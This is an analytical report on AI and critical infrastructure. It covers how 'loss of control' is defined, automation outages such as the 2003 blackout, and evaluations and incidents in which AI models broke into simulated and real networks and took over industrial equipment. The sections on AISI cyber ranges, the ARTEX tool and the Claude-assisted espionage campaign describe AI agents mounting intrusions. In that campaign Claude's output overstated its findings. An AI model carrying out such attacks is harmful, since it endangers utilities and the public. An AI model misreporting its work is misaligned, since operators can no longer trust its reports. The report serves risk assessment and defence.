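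*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) at first discusses attacks on power grids and waterworks under terrorism and reserves "loss of control" for AI itself. It then gives three ways this loss of control could happen: someone deliberately releases a dangerous AI agent, automated AI research advances faster than its safeguards, or society gradually becomes dependent on AI.

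People can lose control of infrastructure by gradually coming to depend on AI, even if the AI never disobeys anyone. Companies that refuse to let AI make decisions fall behind competitors that allow it. The work then becomes too fast and complicated for people to follow, so the companies need still more AI to manage it. Eventually nobody can remove AI from essential infrastructure without risking collapse, and people have lost the skills to take over.

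The argument about dependence is plausible, and the pressure from competitors is real. But Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that a single "loss of control event" would jeopardise human security. That might be true of a runaway superintelligence, but it makes little sense for gradual dependence, which is not an event and which a government could slow by requiring utilities to keep trained staff. A reader who agrees that utilities are becoming too reliant on AI could easily mistake this for evidence of a much larger catastrophe.

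Official documents can confuse these meanings in the same way, because "loss of control" doesn't specify who has lost control of what. A report might begin with hacked waterworks, move on to AI agents that exceed their instructions, and conclude that loss of control is already happening. Each example may be accurate, but the waterworks' staff can replace or reset their controllers, and how often they have had to do so is very weak evidence about the chance of permanently losing control of an AI system. The same confusion may lead someone who thinks superintelligence is far-fetched to ignore a sensible warning about the software that runs a chemical plant.

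It also causes practical problems inside companies. In June 2024, Crichton and colleagues held a workshop with people from government, research and five infrastructure sectors. Participants said organisations were often unsure how to combine official guidance on AI risk with guidance on cybersecurity. One participant called AI risk a "hot potato" that executives passed to one another. It was also unclear what counted as an AI incident and to whom a company should report one.

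### Homeland Security's three categories

The US Department of Homeland Security avoids some of this confusion by sorting the risks according to AI's part in them. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, traces the scheme to guidance that the department's cyber agency, CISA, issued in December 2023 and developed in 2024. It has three categories:

- Attacks using AI, for example to write messages that trick employees into giving away sensitive information.
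- Attacks on AI systems that support infrastructure, for example by manipulating them into doing something harmful.
- Failures in the design or implementation of AI, which make it malfunction or behave in harmful ways that nobody intended.

These categories help a utility because they call for different work. Its network defenders have to deal with attackers who use AI, the staff who maintain its AI systems have to protect them from tampering, and its managers have to decide what to buy and how to test it. But the scheme covers the five meanings unevenly.

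| Meaning | Closest Homeland Security category |
|---|---|
| An attacker takes over or blinds the controls | Attacks using AI, or attacks on AI if the attacker manipulates the utility's own system |
| The utility's AI runs the process badly | Failures in design or implementation |
| An AI agent interferes without being told to | Failures in design or implementation, although the agent may belong to someone else |
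| Operators cannot manage without AI | None that fits well |
| A supplier or foreign state can switch off a shared service | None that fits well |

Staff can become unable to work without an AI system even if it never fails, because the more reliable it is, the less they practice doing the work themselves. An operator can also lose control of infrastructure when a supplier withdraws its service, even if the supplier has not attacked anyone or sold a faulty product.

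Nine federal agencies used the scheme to assess AI risks to infrastructure at the start of 2024. GAO found that all 17 of their assessments identified uses of AI, but only one addressed how likely the risks were. None combined likelihood and harm into an overall level of risk, so the agencies had not established which risks deserved the most attention. The agencies said they had only 90 days and little data, and CISA had not asked them for probabilities in its guidance. The department agreed to improve the guidance, but in January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that had required the assessments.

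### Four failures without advanced AI

Infrastructure operators relied on automation long before generative AI, and it has already failed in most of the ways people now fear from AI. None of the following four outages involved advanced AI.

#### North America, August 2003

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes how operators at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, lost track of the condition of their own grid. Soon after 2:14 p.m., their alarm software stalled without any sign that it had stopped, so they took the absence of alarms to mean that all was well.

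When the utility's main server failed at 2:41, it automatically passed its programs, including the stalled alarm program, to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Paper charts in the control room kept scrolling while their pens drew the last valid reading as a flat line, and nobody appears to have noticed. Technicians restarted the main server at 3:08 and thought they had solved the problem, but they did not ask the operators whether the alarms were working. The alarms were still down, and the operators first told the technicians so at 3:42.

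Meanwhile, three high-voltage lines had touched overgrown trees and shut down, which put more load on the remaining lines. A neighbouring company had phoned about trouble on one of the lines, but a FirstEnergy operator dismissed the information because it did not match what his own tools showed. The software kept the operators from seeing the line failures while there was still time to act, but it did not cause the failures.

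Shortly after 4 p.m. the failure spread across eight American states and Ontario, an area with about 50 million people. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days. *Looking Back at Blackout 2003*, by Ontario's grid operator, IESO, explains how engineers restored power there. They first had to restart the generators, many of which needed electricity from the grid to start. Then they reconnected the high-voltage lines and the most important users, and finally the local distributors.

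Ontario's grid was running again within 30 hours, but it did not have enough generators back at full output until 22 August. Until then, homes and businesses had to cut their peak use by 15% to 20%, and parts of the province had rolling blackouts. Automatic protective equipment had also helped by cutting off the north-west of the province and the Niagara area from the collapsing grid. A hydroelectric station at Niagara kept running and helped to restart the rest.

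#### CrowdStrike, July 2024

On 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to software that protects Windows computers from hackers. The update made the software look for a 21st value in a list of 20, and the computers crashed. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed. Airlines, hospitals, banks and some emergency call centres lost systems they needed.

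CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines could not stay on long enough to receive the correction. Technicians had to start them one at a time in a restricted mode and delete the bad file. Most were working again within about a week. Delta Air Lines took five days to recover and cancelled about 7,000 flights.

This was a common-mode failure, in which many systems fail at once because they share a component. It was also a mild version of the supplier problem. CrowdStrike meant no harm, but it could stop millions of computers at once because its customers let it change their software automatically.

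#### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost almost all their electricity within seconds on 28 April 2025. European investigators found that the voltage on the grid had risen too high. Power plants disconnected automatically, many to protect their own equipment. This contributed to the blackout by raising the voltage further, which caused more plants to disconnect.

No operator could have intervened once the collapse began, but people were essential to the recovery. They brought in power from France and Morocco, started hydroelectric plants that can run without outside electricity, and gradually joined the working areas. Portugal's main grid was back after about 12 hours and Spain's after about 16.

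#### Amazon, October 2025

Amazon's cloud business maintains address records that let other software find its services. On 20 October 2025, two automated programs that update these records at its data centres in northern Virginia interfered with each other and deleted the address of an important database. The automation could not repair the error, so engineers corrected it by hand.

The database was reachable again in under three hours, but by then other Amazon services had so many problems that full recovery took about 15 hours. The services that failed included banking apps, the messaging service Signal and the website of Britain's tax authority. Their owners could not fix the fault themselves, so those without a backup had to wait for Amazon.

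### Why recovery depends on manual fallback

People had to do the decisive work by hand in all four recoveries, but their needs were very different. Grid engineers needed power stations that could start without a grid, CrowdStrike's customers needed enough technicians to visit the machines, and Amazon's customers needed a second provider. A utility that promises to "go manual" in an emergency must therefore be able to specify who will do what, with which equipment, and how long they can keep it up.

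Backup equipment offers little protection if it shares the original's faults, as FirstEnergy's backup server did. MITRE advises operators to keep standby systems in different locations, store copies of their settings outside the corporate network, and maintain a separate means of communication that uses different technology. Two AI control systems built on the same model could also make the same mistake at the same moment, so one would be a poor backup for the other.

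AI would make recovery harder if companies installed it and then got rid of the people and equipment needed to operate without it. Ordinary software can also make recovery harder. When FirstEnergy's technicians finally learned that the alarms had failed, they and the operators discussed restarting the whole control system, which later proved to be the only fix. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that they decided against it because the grid was already precarious and the operators would have had even fewer tools during the restart.

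## Attackers who use AI against infrastructure

Hackers have caused blackouts, flooding and fires by taking over industrial equipment, but as of early December 2026 there is no public evidence that they needed AI to do it. AI has made it faster and cheaper to break into office networks. In laboratory tests it has also taken control of machinery.

An attacker who wants to cut off a town's water by computer usually has to complete five steps in order: find a weakness, enter the utility's office network, cross from there to the operational technology, understand the physical process well enough to harm it, and do damage that staff cannot quickly undo by hand. The attack fails if any step fails, so its chance of success is the product of the chances of each step succeeding, given that the earlier ones worked.

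Suppose, for illustration, that these chances are 50%, 50%, 20%, 20% and 10%. The product is 0.1%, or one success for every thousand utilities attacked. If AI made the first two steps certain, the attacker could expect four successes in a thousand. If AI instead let the attacker try ten thousand utilities, the attacker could expect ten successes. AI can therefore greatly increase the number of successful attacks even if it doesn't help with the last three steps.

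Attackers can skip the office network when a utility connects a controller directly to the internet, as some American waterworks had done in 2026. Many sites use the same equipment, so someone who learns to sabotage one controller may be able to sabotage hundreds of others the same way.

### Finding a weakness

AI's contribution is clearest in finding unknown flaws. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports how well OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found such flaws in real software and hardware. It solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved between 14% and 17% in each of these groups. Neither model solved any of the hardest challenges.

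The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tracks progress by the length of the security tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of task models could complete with 80% success had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two models released that spring exceeded this trend. They solved almost all of the institute's longest tasks, which take an expert up to 12 hours, so these tasks could no longer measure the models' limits.

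Criminals and spies already have a tool, ARTEX, that uses such models. A Chinese security engineer released it in July 2026 for authorised security testing. A user types a goal in plain language, and AI agents pursue it. ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so it connects to outside ones. The FBI warned in a notice of 13 November that attackers had used ARTEX since at least August against organisations in many sectors, including energy, healthcare and telecommunications. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that the FBI considers ARTEX particularly good at finding systems that owners neglect, such as supplier portals and old services.

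Attackers often don't need to discover new weaknesses to reach infrastructure. As the NCSC's June forecast implied, being able to check many sites for known weaknesses is probably more useful to them than being able to find an unknown one.

### Entering the office network and moving through it

AISI also tests models in simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", requires a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. A newer version of the model completed it in six of ten attempts in May. The network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize models for setting off alarms. The models also started inside the network, so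 the test measures how well they spread through it rather than how well they get in.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and did not expect any model released in 2026 to solve it. On 1 December it announced that two OpenAI models had solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed, and its twelfth stopped because of an unrelated fault. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

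AISI's Zero Energy cyber range simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike earlier ranges, it has no deliberate route in for the models to find. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. In a typical run, GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

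Several conditions made the models' task easier than a real attack:

- AISI had switched off the safeguards that make public versions of the models refuse such work.
- The network had automated protection on its computers, but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion.
- One of Windows' security features was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards.
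- A setup error let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the machines that face the outside world, although they still had no passwords.

The last of these matters most for the second step of the chain, because it spared the models much of the work of getting into the network. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI describing the error as a starting point of "assumed compromise". AISI plans to test future models from both outside and inside the network.

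The lack of defenders in the test matters almost as much, because in a typical run a security team that noticed something odd would have had 15 hours to disconnect the affected machines. But AISI believes the models can do more than they did in the test, and it did not measure how much they could help a skilled human attacker.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, called the result "a significant step up" but warned against treating it as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own, because many are less secure than the simulation. OpenAI had already said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level for cyber risk. A model can reach this level by planning and carrying out new kinds of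 attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal, which is close to what AISI asked Astra to do.

Safeguards on commercial models offer only temporary protection. AISI found in 2026 that the best models that anyone can download were about as good at hacking as leading commercial models released four to seven months earlier. Haigh expects downloadable models to match Astra during 2027.

#### Real break-ins

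In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The company estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few decisions. The group broke into a small number of its targets and stole data. Claude's output exaggerated its findings and sometimes included passwords that did not work. The campaign was espionage, and Anthropic did not report any effect on physical equipment.

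By the autumn of 2026, attackers were using AI far more widely. The FBI reported that some intrusions with the AI hacking tool ARTEX had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. International Business Times' *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* notes that this figure describes the fastest cases, not the average. In South Korea, attackers stole the personal data of about 67,000 people from financial institutions that lacked basic protections such as a second login check.

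The largest campaigns had low known success rates. In October, a group that Microsoft links to the Chinese state used ARTEX to target the accounts of more than 2,250 customers of ConnectWise, an IT management software company. According to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*, the security company Huntress confirmed at least 162 compromises, about 7% of the total. Another Chinese espionage group targeted more than 200 organisations in 14 countries and broke into at least nine. A small group whose software does most of the work can accept such rates, which would disappoint a team of human specialists.

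On 24 November, the NCSC said that the attacks it was seeing were faster but not novel. CISA's alert of 30 November gives much the same advice as the NCSC on defending against such tools. On 5 December, the FBI warned that hackers had been using AI since at least October, with little human involvement, in various stages of attacks on targets that included critical infrastructure. Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* links the warning to recent break-ins at the Agriculture Department, an unclassified CIA system and an FBI database of warrants and background checks. Officials suspect hackers affiliated with China, which denies involvement.

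None of these notices reports that hackers used AI to reach a physical control system. When the FBI says that hackers "targeted" the energy sector, it may mean they stole a power company's customer records, which is a serious crime but does not interrupt the power supply.

An attack can disrupt an essential service without affecting machinery. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that an AI-powered hack disabled some of the online services of Britain's benefits department for days. If such an outage delayed payments, people who depend on benefits could suffer hardship.

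### Crossing to the equipment

Firewalls and buffer networks are supposed to stop an intruder from moving from the office network into the plant. AISI has one range, Cooling Tower, that tests whether AI can get past these defenses. It simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In April, Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete the attack, but it got stuck on the office part of the network, so the attempt revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

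In May, the newer version of Mythos Preview became the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts. This appears to be the institute's latest published result on an industrial range. The Astra models' success on Zero Energy does not show whether they can take control of machinery, because their goal there was to control Windows computers. They are stronger and would probably do better than Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower, but that range has no active defenders either.

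In a more recent test on real equipment, Booz Allen Hamilton, an American defence contractor, had two leading AI models attack a mock factory in Virginia with controllers, sensors, a motor and a robotic arm. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that the models achieved all eight objectives the company set. In one run they went from breaching the outer defences to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In another they found the robotic arm, took control of it and moved it.

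The operators had given the models the network boundaries and general directions, but no technical documents. They also had to approve every risky action, so the models did not run the attacks entirely on their own. Firewalls and separated networks delayed the models or blocked particular actions, and a switch set to local control prevented them from starting a motor remotely, according to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026). In other cases the models got around the defences.

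Booz Allen sells security services, so it has an interest in alarming results. But the details are plausible because the models mostly relied on default passwords and the equipment's own commands, which a skilled engineer could also have used. The models combined work that would normally occupy several specialists for days, which is consistent with the NCSC's account of real attacks on office networks.

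The nearest thing to a real case is an attack on a Mexican water utility in January 2026. The attacker used commercial AI, mostly Claude, to map the networks of several government organisations. The AI identified a management interface at the utility as a possible route to its equipment, a valuable target that a hacker without industrial experience could have overlooked. Dragos, an industrial security company, found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems.

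### Understanding the physical process

An intruder who reaches a controller still has to know what it does. Closing one valve may burst a pipe, while closing another only triggers an alarm. The effect depends on the plant's layout, its safety equipment and how quickly staff will notice. Much of this information is found only in the plant's own drawings or known only to the people who work there.

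State hackers have traditionally spent a long time collecting information about their targets. American agencies reported in February 2024 that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, had broken into the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. The networks had little value for ordinary espionage, so the agencies judged that the group was positioning itself to disrupt these services in a crisis. In a summary prepared for Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, Dragos warns of similar activity in the nuclear sector and notes that data stolen from control networks can help an adversary build tools for a later attack.

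Volt Typhoon did not need AI for its intrusions. It mostly used stolen accounts and software already present on its victims' computers, which made it hard to notice. By contrast, the NCSC said in March 2026 that attacks by the AI models of the time tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). A group that wants to stay hidden for five years has good reason not to use AI agents against its most valuable targets, although it could safely use AI on its own computers to study stolen plans.

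Researchers disagree about who would gain most at this step. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, argued in *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* that machine learning would help advanced attackers model an industrial process and so make fewer mistakes, but that weaker attackers were unlikely to benefit. The paper predates the current kind of AI model. The FBI now says that ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise run complex operations, but the agency is describing break-ins to office systems. No public case shows an unskilled attacker using AI to work out how to damage a plant.

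The security company Frenos tested whether ten AI models could plan attacks on simulated water and power systems. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that the best three commercial models produced workable plans in 89.5% to 92.9% of attempts. Among models that anyone can download, the best foreign one did so in 36.2% of attempts and the best American one in 5.2%.

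"Workable" is generous, because Frenos gave the models information about the systems that a real attacker would have to steal. It also found that the models sometimes left out essential steps or assumed access they did not have. Such mistakes have no consequences on paper, but in a live attack they could alert the operators or leave the attack with no effect.

The gap between commercial and downloadable models is encouraging for now. On the ARTEX installations that attackers ran, the FBI found mostly Chinese models, especially cheap ones from DeepSeek that do not appear to refuse hacking requests. If Frenos's results are a good guide, the models that attackers currently prefer are much better at breaking into networks than at planning what to do to a waterworks once inside. But downloadable models have been catching up quickly, so the gap may close.

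### Causing harm that lasts

Attackers have reached physical equipment several times, and the results have varied from almost nothing to fires.

| Attack | Use of AI | Reached physical controls? | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's grid, 2015 | None | Yes | About 225,000 customers lost power for up to six hours |
| Ukraine's grid, 2016 | None | Yes | Part of Kyiv lost power for about an hour |
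| Espionage with Claude, disclosed November 2025 | Extensive | No known case | Stolen data |
| Polish energy sites, December 2025 | None known | Yes | Damaged devices and lost monitoring, but no blackout |
| Mexican water utility, January 2026 | Mapped the network | No evidence of it | None |
| American water utilities, 2026 | No public evidence | Yes | Pressure loss and flooding |
| ARTEX campaigns, from August 2026 | Extensive | No known case | Stolen data and accounts |
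| French refrigerators and hydroelectric plants, October 2026 | Alleged without evidence | Yes | Spoiled food, at least 15 fires, "moderate effects" at the plants |

Both Ukrainian blackouts were short because engineers went to the substations and restored the power by hand. The same Russian group, Sandworm, carried out both attacks, and it automated more of the second, in 2016, with software that could send commands to the grid's equipment without anyone at a keyboard. Dragos later concluded that the hackers had also tried to disable protective devices, so that engineers would damage the equipment when they turned the power back on. According to Dragos, this failed because the hackers made errors, even though they were a capable state group that had studied the grid closely.

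In Poland, the attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms on 29 December 2025, along with a plant that heats the homes of almost half a million people. They destroyed some of the devices that grid companies used to monitor and control the farms. The farms kept generating electricity, and the heating plant kept running. The attackers had completed the third step at dozens of sites but did not cause a blackout.

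The French attack shows that an attacker may need little understanding. On the night of 11 October 2026, hackers turned up the temperature in the refrigerators of supermarkets, butchers and food factories. They targeted about 700 sites, and some units overheated and caught fire. The Straits Times' *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks* reports that the costs could reach tens of millions of euros, and that cybersecurity experts thought the attack had been easy. Some of the units were obsolete or ran outdated software.

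The hackers needed little knowledge of the process to know that warm meat spoils. They also attacked while the shops were empty, so the food was ruined by the time staff could turn the refrigerators back down in the morning. Manual control is of little use when the damage is done before anyone arrives. A water utility with a day's supply in its tanks has more time to respond, as long as someone is monitoring the tanks.

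France's cyber agency, ANSSI, blamed a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards for cyberattacks on fridges in France and said the unit had also targeted several small hydroelectric plants, as MTPR's *France accuses Iran of cyber 'sabotage' in fridge attacks* (2026) reports. Iran called the accusations baseless, according to KJZZ's *Iran denies it was behind cyber fridge attacks targeting France* (2026). A second wave in November hit more than 100 businesses across Europe and forced French blood banks to move some blood to other cold stores.

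US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 12 November that Iran had used "a Chinese model" in the attacks. Freedom Bunker's *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026) notes that he gave no evidence and that Chinese state media denied it. Either AI or an ordinary script could have helped the hackers repeat a simple attack at 700 addresses. The attack is a warning about AI mainly because an attacker with AI agents could do the same to many kinds of equipment instead of one.

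Other attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven American states during 2026 and knocked a British gas-turbine plant offline for four days. Nobody has publicly attributed these attacks to AI either. The plant's outage lasted much longer than either of the Ukrainian blackouts, but a national grid can usually make up for the loss of one small power station, which is seldom possible when a town loses its waterworks.

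### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

Attackers and defenders can both use AI to find flaws, but an attacker can exploit a flaw as soon as the AI finds it, while a defender has to report it to the manufacturer, wait for a fix, test it and install it on every affected machine. AI speeds up finding flaws much more than installing fixes. Unless owners can install fixes faster, more discoveries by well-meaning researchers may simply add to the backlog of repairs.

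Haigh advised organisations to fix flaws within hours rather than days. This is reasonable for an office, but a water treatment plant can seldom stop at such short notice, and manufacturers may no longer issue security updates for its older equipment. The NCSC recommends replacing or disconnecting internet-facing systems that their owners cannot scan, update or monitor. In the meantime, it tells owners to assume that someone may already have broken in.

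Disconnecting controllers protects them from AI attackers as well as human ones, since no model can send commands to a controller it cannot reach. *FBI working with private sector and US allies* (Combs, 2026) reports that the FBI's Jason Bilnoski also advised keeping certain infrastructure devices offline. Utilities would again have to pay staff to drive to distant pumping stations, which many small ones cannot afford. This makes the weakest operators the most likely victims, as several experts argued in the Institute for Security and Technology's survey.

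#### Speed against noise

Defenders' best remaining advantage is that AI attackers are easy to detect. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a June study that tested leading AI systems in realistic networks, found that they missed hidden ways in, varied greatly from one run to the next, struggled with long attacks and left warning signs when defenders were watching. It concluded that they were far from reliable at completing an attack from beginning to end. Six months later, the Astra models' perfect record on Zero Energy weakened the findings about reliability and long attacks, but not the finding about warning signs, because nobody was watching that network.

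A warning helps only if someone acts on it in time. The FBI says ARTEX produces noisy traffic but works so quickly that defenders have little time to coordinate a response. A large bank with an overnight security team might stop a three-hour intrusion, but a rural water company whose only IT contractor works on weekdays would not. In one of Booz Allen's runs, the models needed about 16 minutes, which is too short for anyone to rely on a human response.

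Automated defences could close some of this gap. Booz Allen tested 18 American and Chinese models and says that countermeasures designed against AI attackers cut the attackers' success by more than 95%, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Report Finds AI Model Can Run Full Intrusion Unaided*. The company sells such a product, so other researchers should check the figure before a utility relies on it. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) caution in *SoK*, a review of research on AI and infrastructure security, that researchers often test defences offline and on systems they fully understand. Plants run continuously, contain old equipment and leave few opportunities for testing. Automatically blocking a suspicious command is a nuisance in an office but could be dangerous in a chemical plant.

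Physical safeguards have held up better than software in these tests and attacks. The local-control switch in Booz Allen's factory stopped a remote command, and Ukraine's engineers restored power by hand. A float switch on a water tank would work the same way. These devices use old technology and cost less than a security team, and an attacker has to be on site to tamper with them.

AI probably now helps attackers more than it helps poorly maintained utilities, which have done little to benefit from it. Well-run utilities can use AI to find their flaws before attackers do, and they have staff who can respond to alarms. Whether attackers or defenders benefit more overall will depend more on how quickly thousands of small operators can replace or disconnect their old equipment than on which side has the better model.

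### Reporting attacks

Judgements about AI's part in attacks depend on what victims, companies and governments disclose, which is rather little. When food spoiled in the refrigerators of shops on American military bases in the summer of 2026, officials privately suspected Iran. By November the Pentagon had not said publicly whether a cyberattack was the cause.

The victim of an attack may not know whether the attacker used AI. A water company sees only the commands that arrive at its equipment, and those can look the same whether a person or a model sent them. Speed is a clue, but ordinary automated tools are fast too. Anthropic could describe the 2025 espionage campaign in detail because the hackers used its service. When hackers run a downloaded model on their own computers, no company has a record of what they asked it to do. Public evidence therefore probably understates how often attackers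 use downloadable models, which the FBI found to be common among attackers who use ARTEX.

In 2022, Congress ordered CISA to write rules requiring infrastructure operators to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. In November 2026, the White House held talks on reporting attacks. Faster reports would let one utility warn others before an automated campaign reached them, although the 72-hour limit is long compared with some intrusions, which take three hours. Reports would be most useful for judging AI's effects if they stated how far along the attack chain the attackers got and what evidence, if any, pointed to AI. Reports of failed attacks, such as the one on the Mexican water utility, would be especially useful because they show the step at which the attacker was stopped.

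## AI placed inside the running of infrastructure

Operators can also lose control of infrastructure without an attack, if AI they installed themselves gives bad advice or makes a bad change. In 2026 most of that AI forecasts, inspects and advises, and people still give most of the commands. The main risk is therefore that staff follow wrong advice or gradually forget how to work without the AI's advice.

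### Where utilities use AI

Some uses of AI are much closer to the machinery than others. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by nine security agencies from the United States and six partner countries, sorts the uses by level, from the machinery up to the business offices. At the lowest levels, some newer controllers run small prediction models that spot abnormal readings, balance loads or keep equipment in a known safe state. Higher up, models search control system data for early signs of a fault, or predict when a machine will need maintenance. Engineers have used simpler statistical versions of these models for years. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots and many AI agents, are usually found in the business offices, where they sometimes process data exported from the plant.

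ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists two machine-learning tools that the Texas grid operator was already using. One forecasts how much charge batteries will hold and how much electricity large flexible customers will use. The other detects unusual prices in the electricity market. ERCOT also saw potential for AI in dispatch, which means deciding which power stations run and at what output.

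California's grid operator uses AI agents to help review requests to shut down power stations and power lines for repairs. Staff have to check that the grid can manage without the equipment. They receive more than 500 new requests a day for power stations and 200 for lines, from much of the western United States, and the reviews take about 40 hours of staff time. Khuhro (2026), in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, reports that each night the agents analyse more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes, compare them with past cases and flag anything odd before the reviewers start work. The reviewers see the evidence and make the final decision. Khuhro is an executive at OATI, the company that built the system, and gives no error rate for it.

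Many energy companies are at a much earlier stage. In an October 2025 survey of more than 160 energy executives, 96% called AI a strategic focus, but 42% were still exploring it or had only begun to introduce it, according to POWER, a trade magazine. National Grid Partners' *2026 Utility Innovation Survey* (2026) reports that 78% of American utility innovation leaders were deploying at least one AI application to manage demand for new grid connections, but 84% of their organisations took more than a year to move a project from pilot to full use. National Grid Partners invests in AI start-ups, so it has some interest in showing strong demand for AI.

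Few companies let AI run equipment by itself. *AI In Grid Operations*, by the research consultancy Verdantix, describes rapid growth in the use of AI for forecasting and planning, but limited use in autonomous real-time control because of security, regulatory and operational risks. This caution may not last, since S&P Global reports that energy companies have invested faster than other industries in autonomous AI agents. Both findings are about the energy industry and are weak evidence about water or transport.

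Regulators are only beginning to find out what AI utilities have installed. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission gave electricity, gas and water utilities 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026) adds that utilities will have to report twice a year, and quotes an official who called a possible AI failure or misconfiguration "a new risk category". In October, Connecticut's attorney general asked for an inquiry into AI use by his state's utilities. He knew that they used AI, but the extent was not public, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026).

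*Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) quotes an expert who thinks that most utilities "could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why".

### The case for AI in operations

Grid operators have more to monitor than they used to, and AI can take over some of that work. Wind and solar output changes with the weather, and data centres add very large new loads. Khuhro notes that operators also often have less experience of unusual conditions than their predecessors had.

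AI can also find faults before they cause outages. NEETRAC (2026), a power research centre at Georgia Tech, describes a system at Baltimore Gas and Electric that uses drones and AI to look for cracks, breaks and decay in poles and insulators. Inspections that took hours now take minutes, and crews need to climb towers less often. Con Edison, which serves New York City, told Utility Dive that it uses AI to identify possible equipment problems before they affect customers or public safety.

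Handling alarms is another promising use of AI, because a control room can receive more of them in a storm than anyone has time to read. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI, 2026) offers a trial version of a tool that ranks alarms by urgency and answers questions about them in plain English. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) presents an alarm tool from a US national laboratory that runs on the site's own computers. Such tools might have helped the Ohio operators who lost track of their grid in 2003 after their alarm software stalled, but not if the tools had also stopped updating without warning.

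Failing to automate also does harm. Self-healing equipment, an ordinary form of automation that does not need AI, can locate a fault on local power lines, isolate it and restore power to the customers around it. The US Department of Energy says this equipment can halve both the number of customers who lose power and the total time they spend without it. Yet only 12% of utilities in a 2026 survey had fully installed it, and 52% named capital cost as the biggest barrier, according to T&D World's *75% of Utilities Face 'Higher Operational Risk'*. An electrical equipment maker sponsored the survey, but the low figure still suggests that many customers wait longer than necessary for their power to return.

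### How AI could weaken control

#### Unfamiliar conditions

A model learns from past data and may become less accurate as conditions change, which engineers call drift. If a utility trained its demand forecast before a large data centre opened nearby, the training data include no single customer that uses as much power as a town. The forecasts will still look as precise as before. Training data also include few emergencies, so the model may perform worst when operators most need help.

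Poor records make this worse. Matt Wakefield of EPRI told EPRI Journal (2026) that many utility data sources, including equipment maps, are not completely accurate. He thinks AI can still support sound decisions, but only if utilities understand these limits and design each use around them.

#### Confident wrong advice

A language model can give a fluent answer that is wrong. *Advanced AI fails test on grid knowledge* (Behr, 2025) reports that in late 2025 EPRI tested leading models on questions that grid engineers should be able to answer, and the models did badly. OpenAI's GPT-5 did best on the difficult open-ended questions. Models have improved a lot since then, so the scores are a poor guide to what a utility could buy today. ERCOT's more basic objection is that these models work by probability and are not adapted to the physics of a power system. It therefore considers them of limited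 reliability in critical uses, though promising as support for experts.

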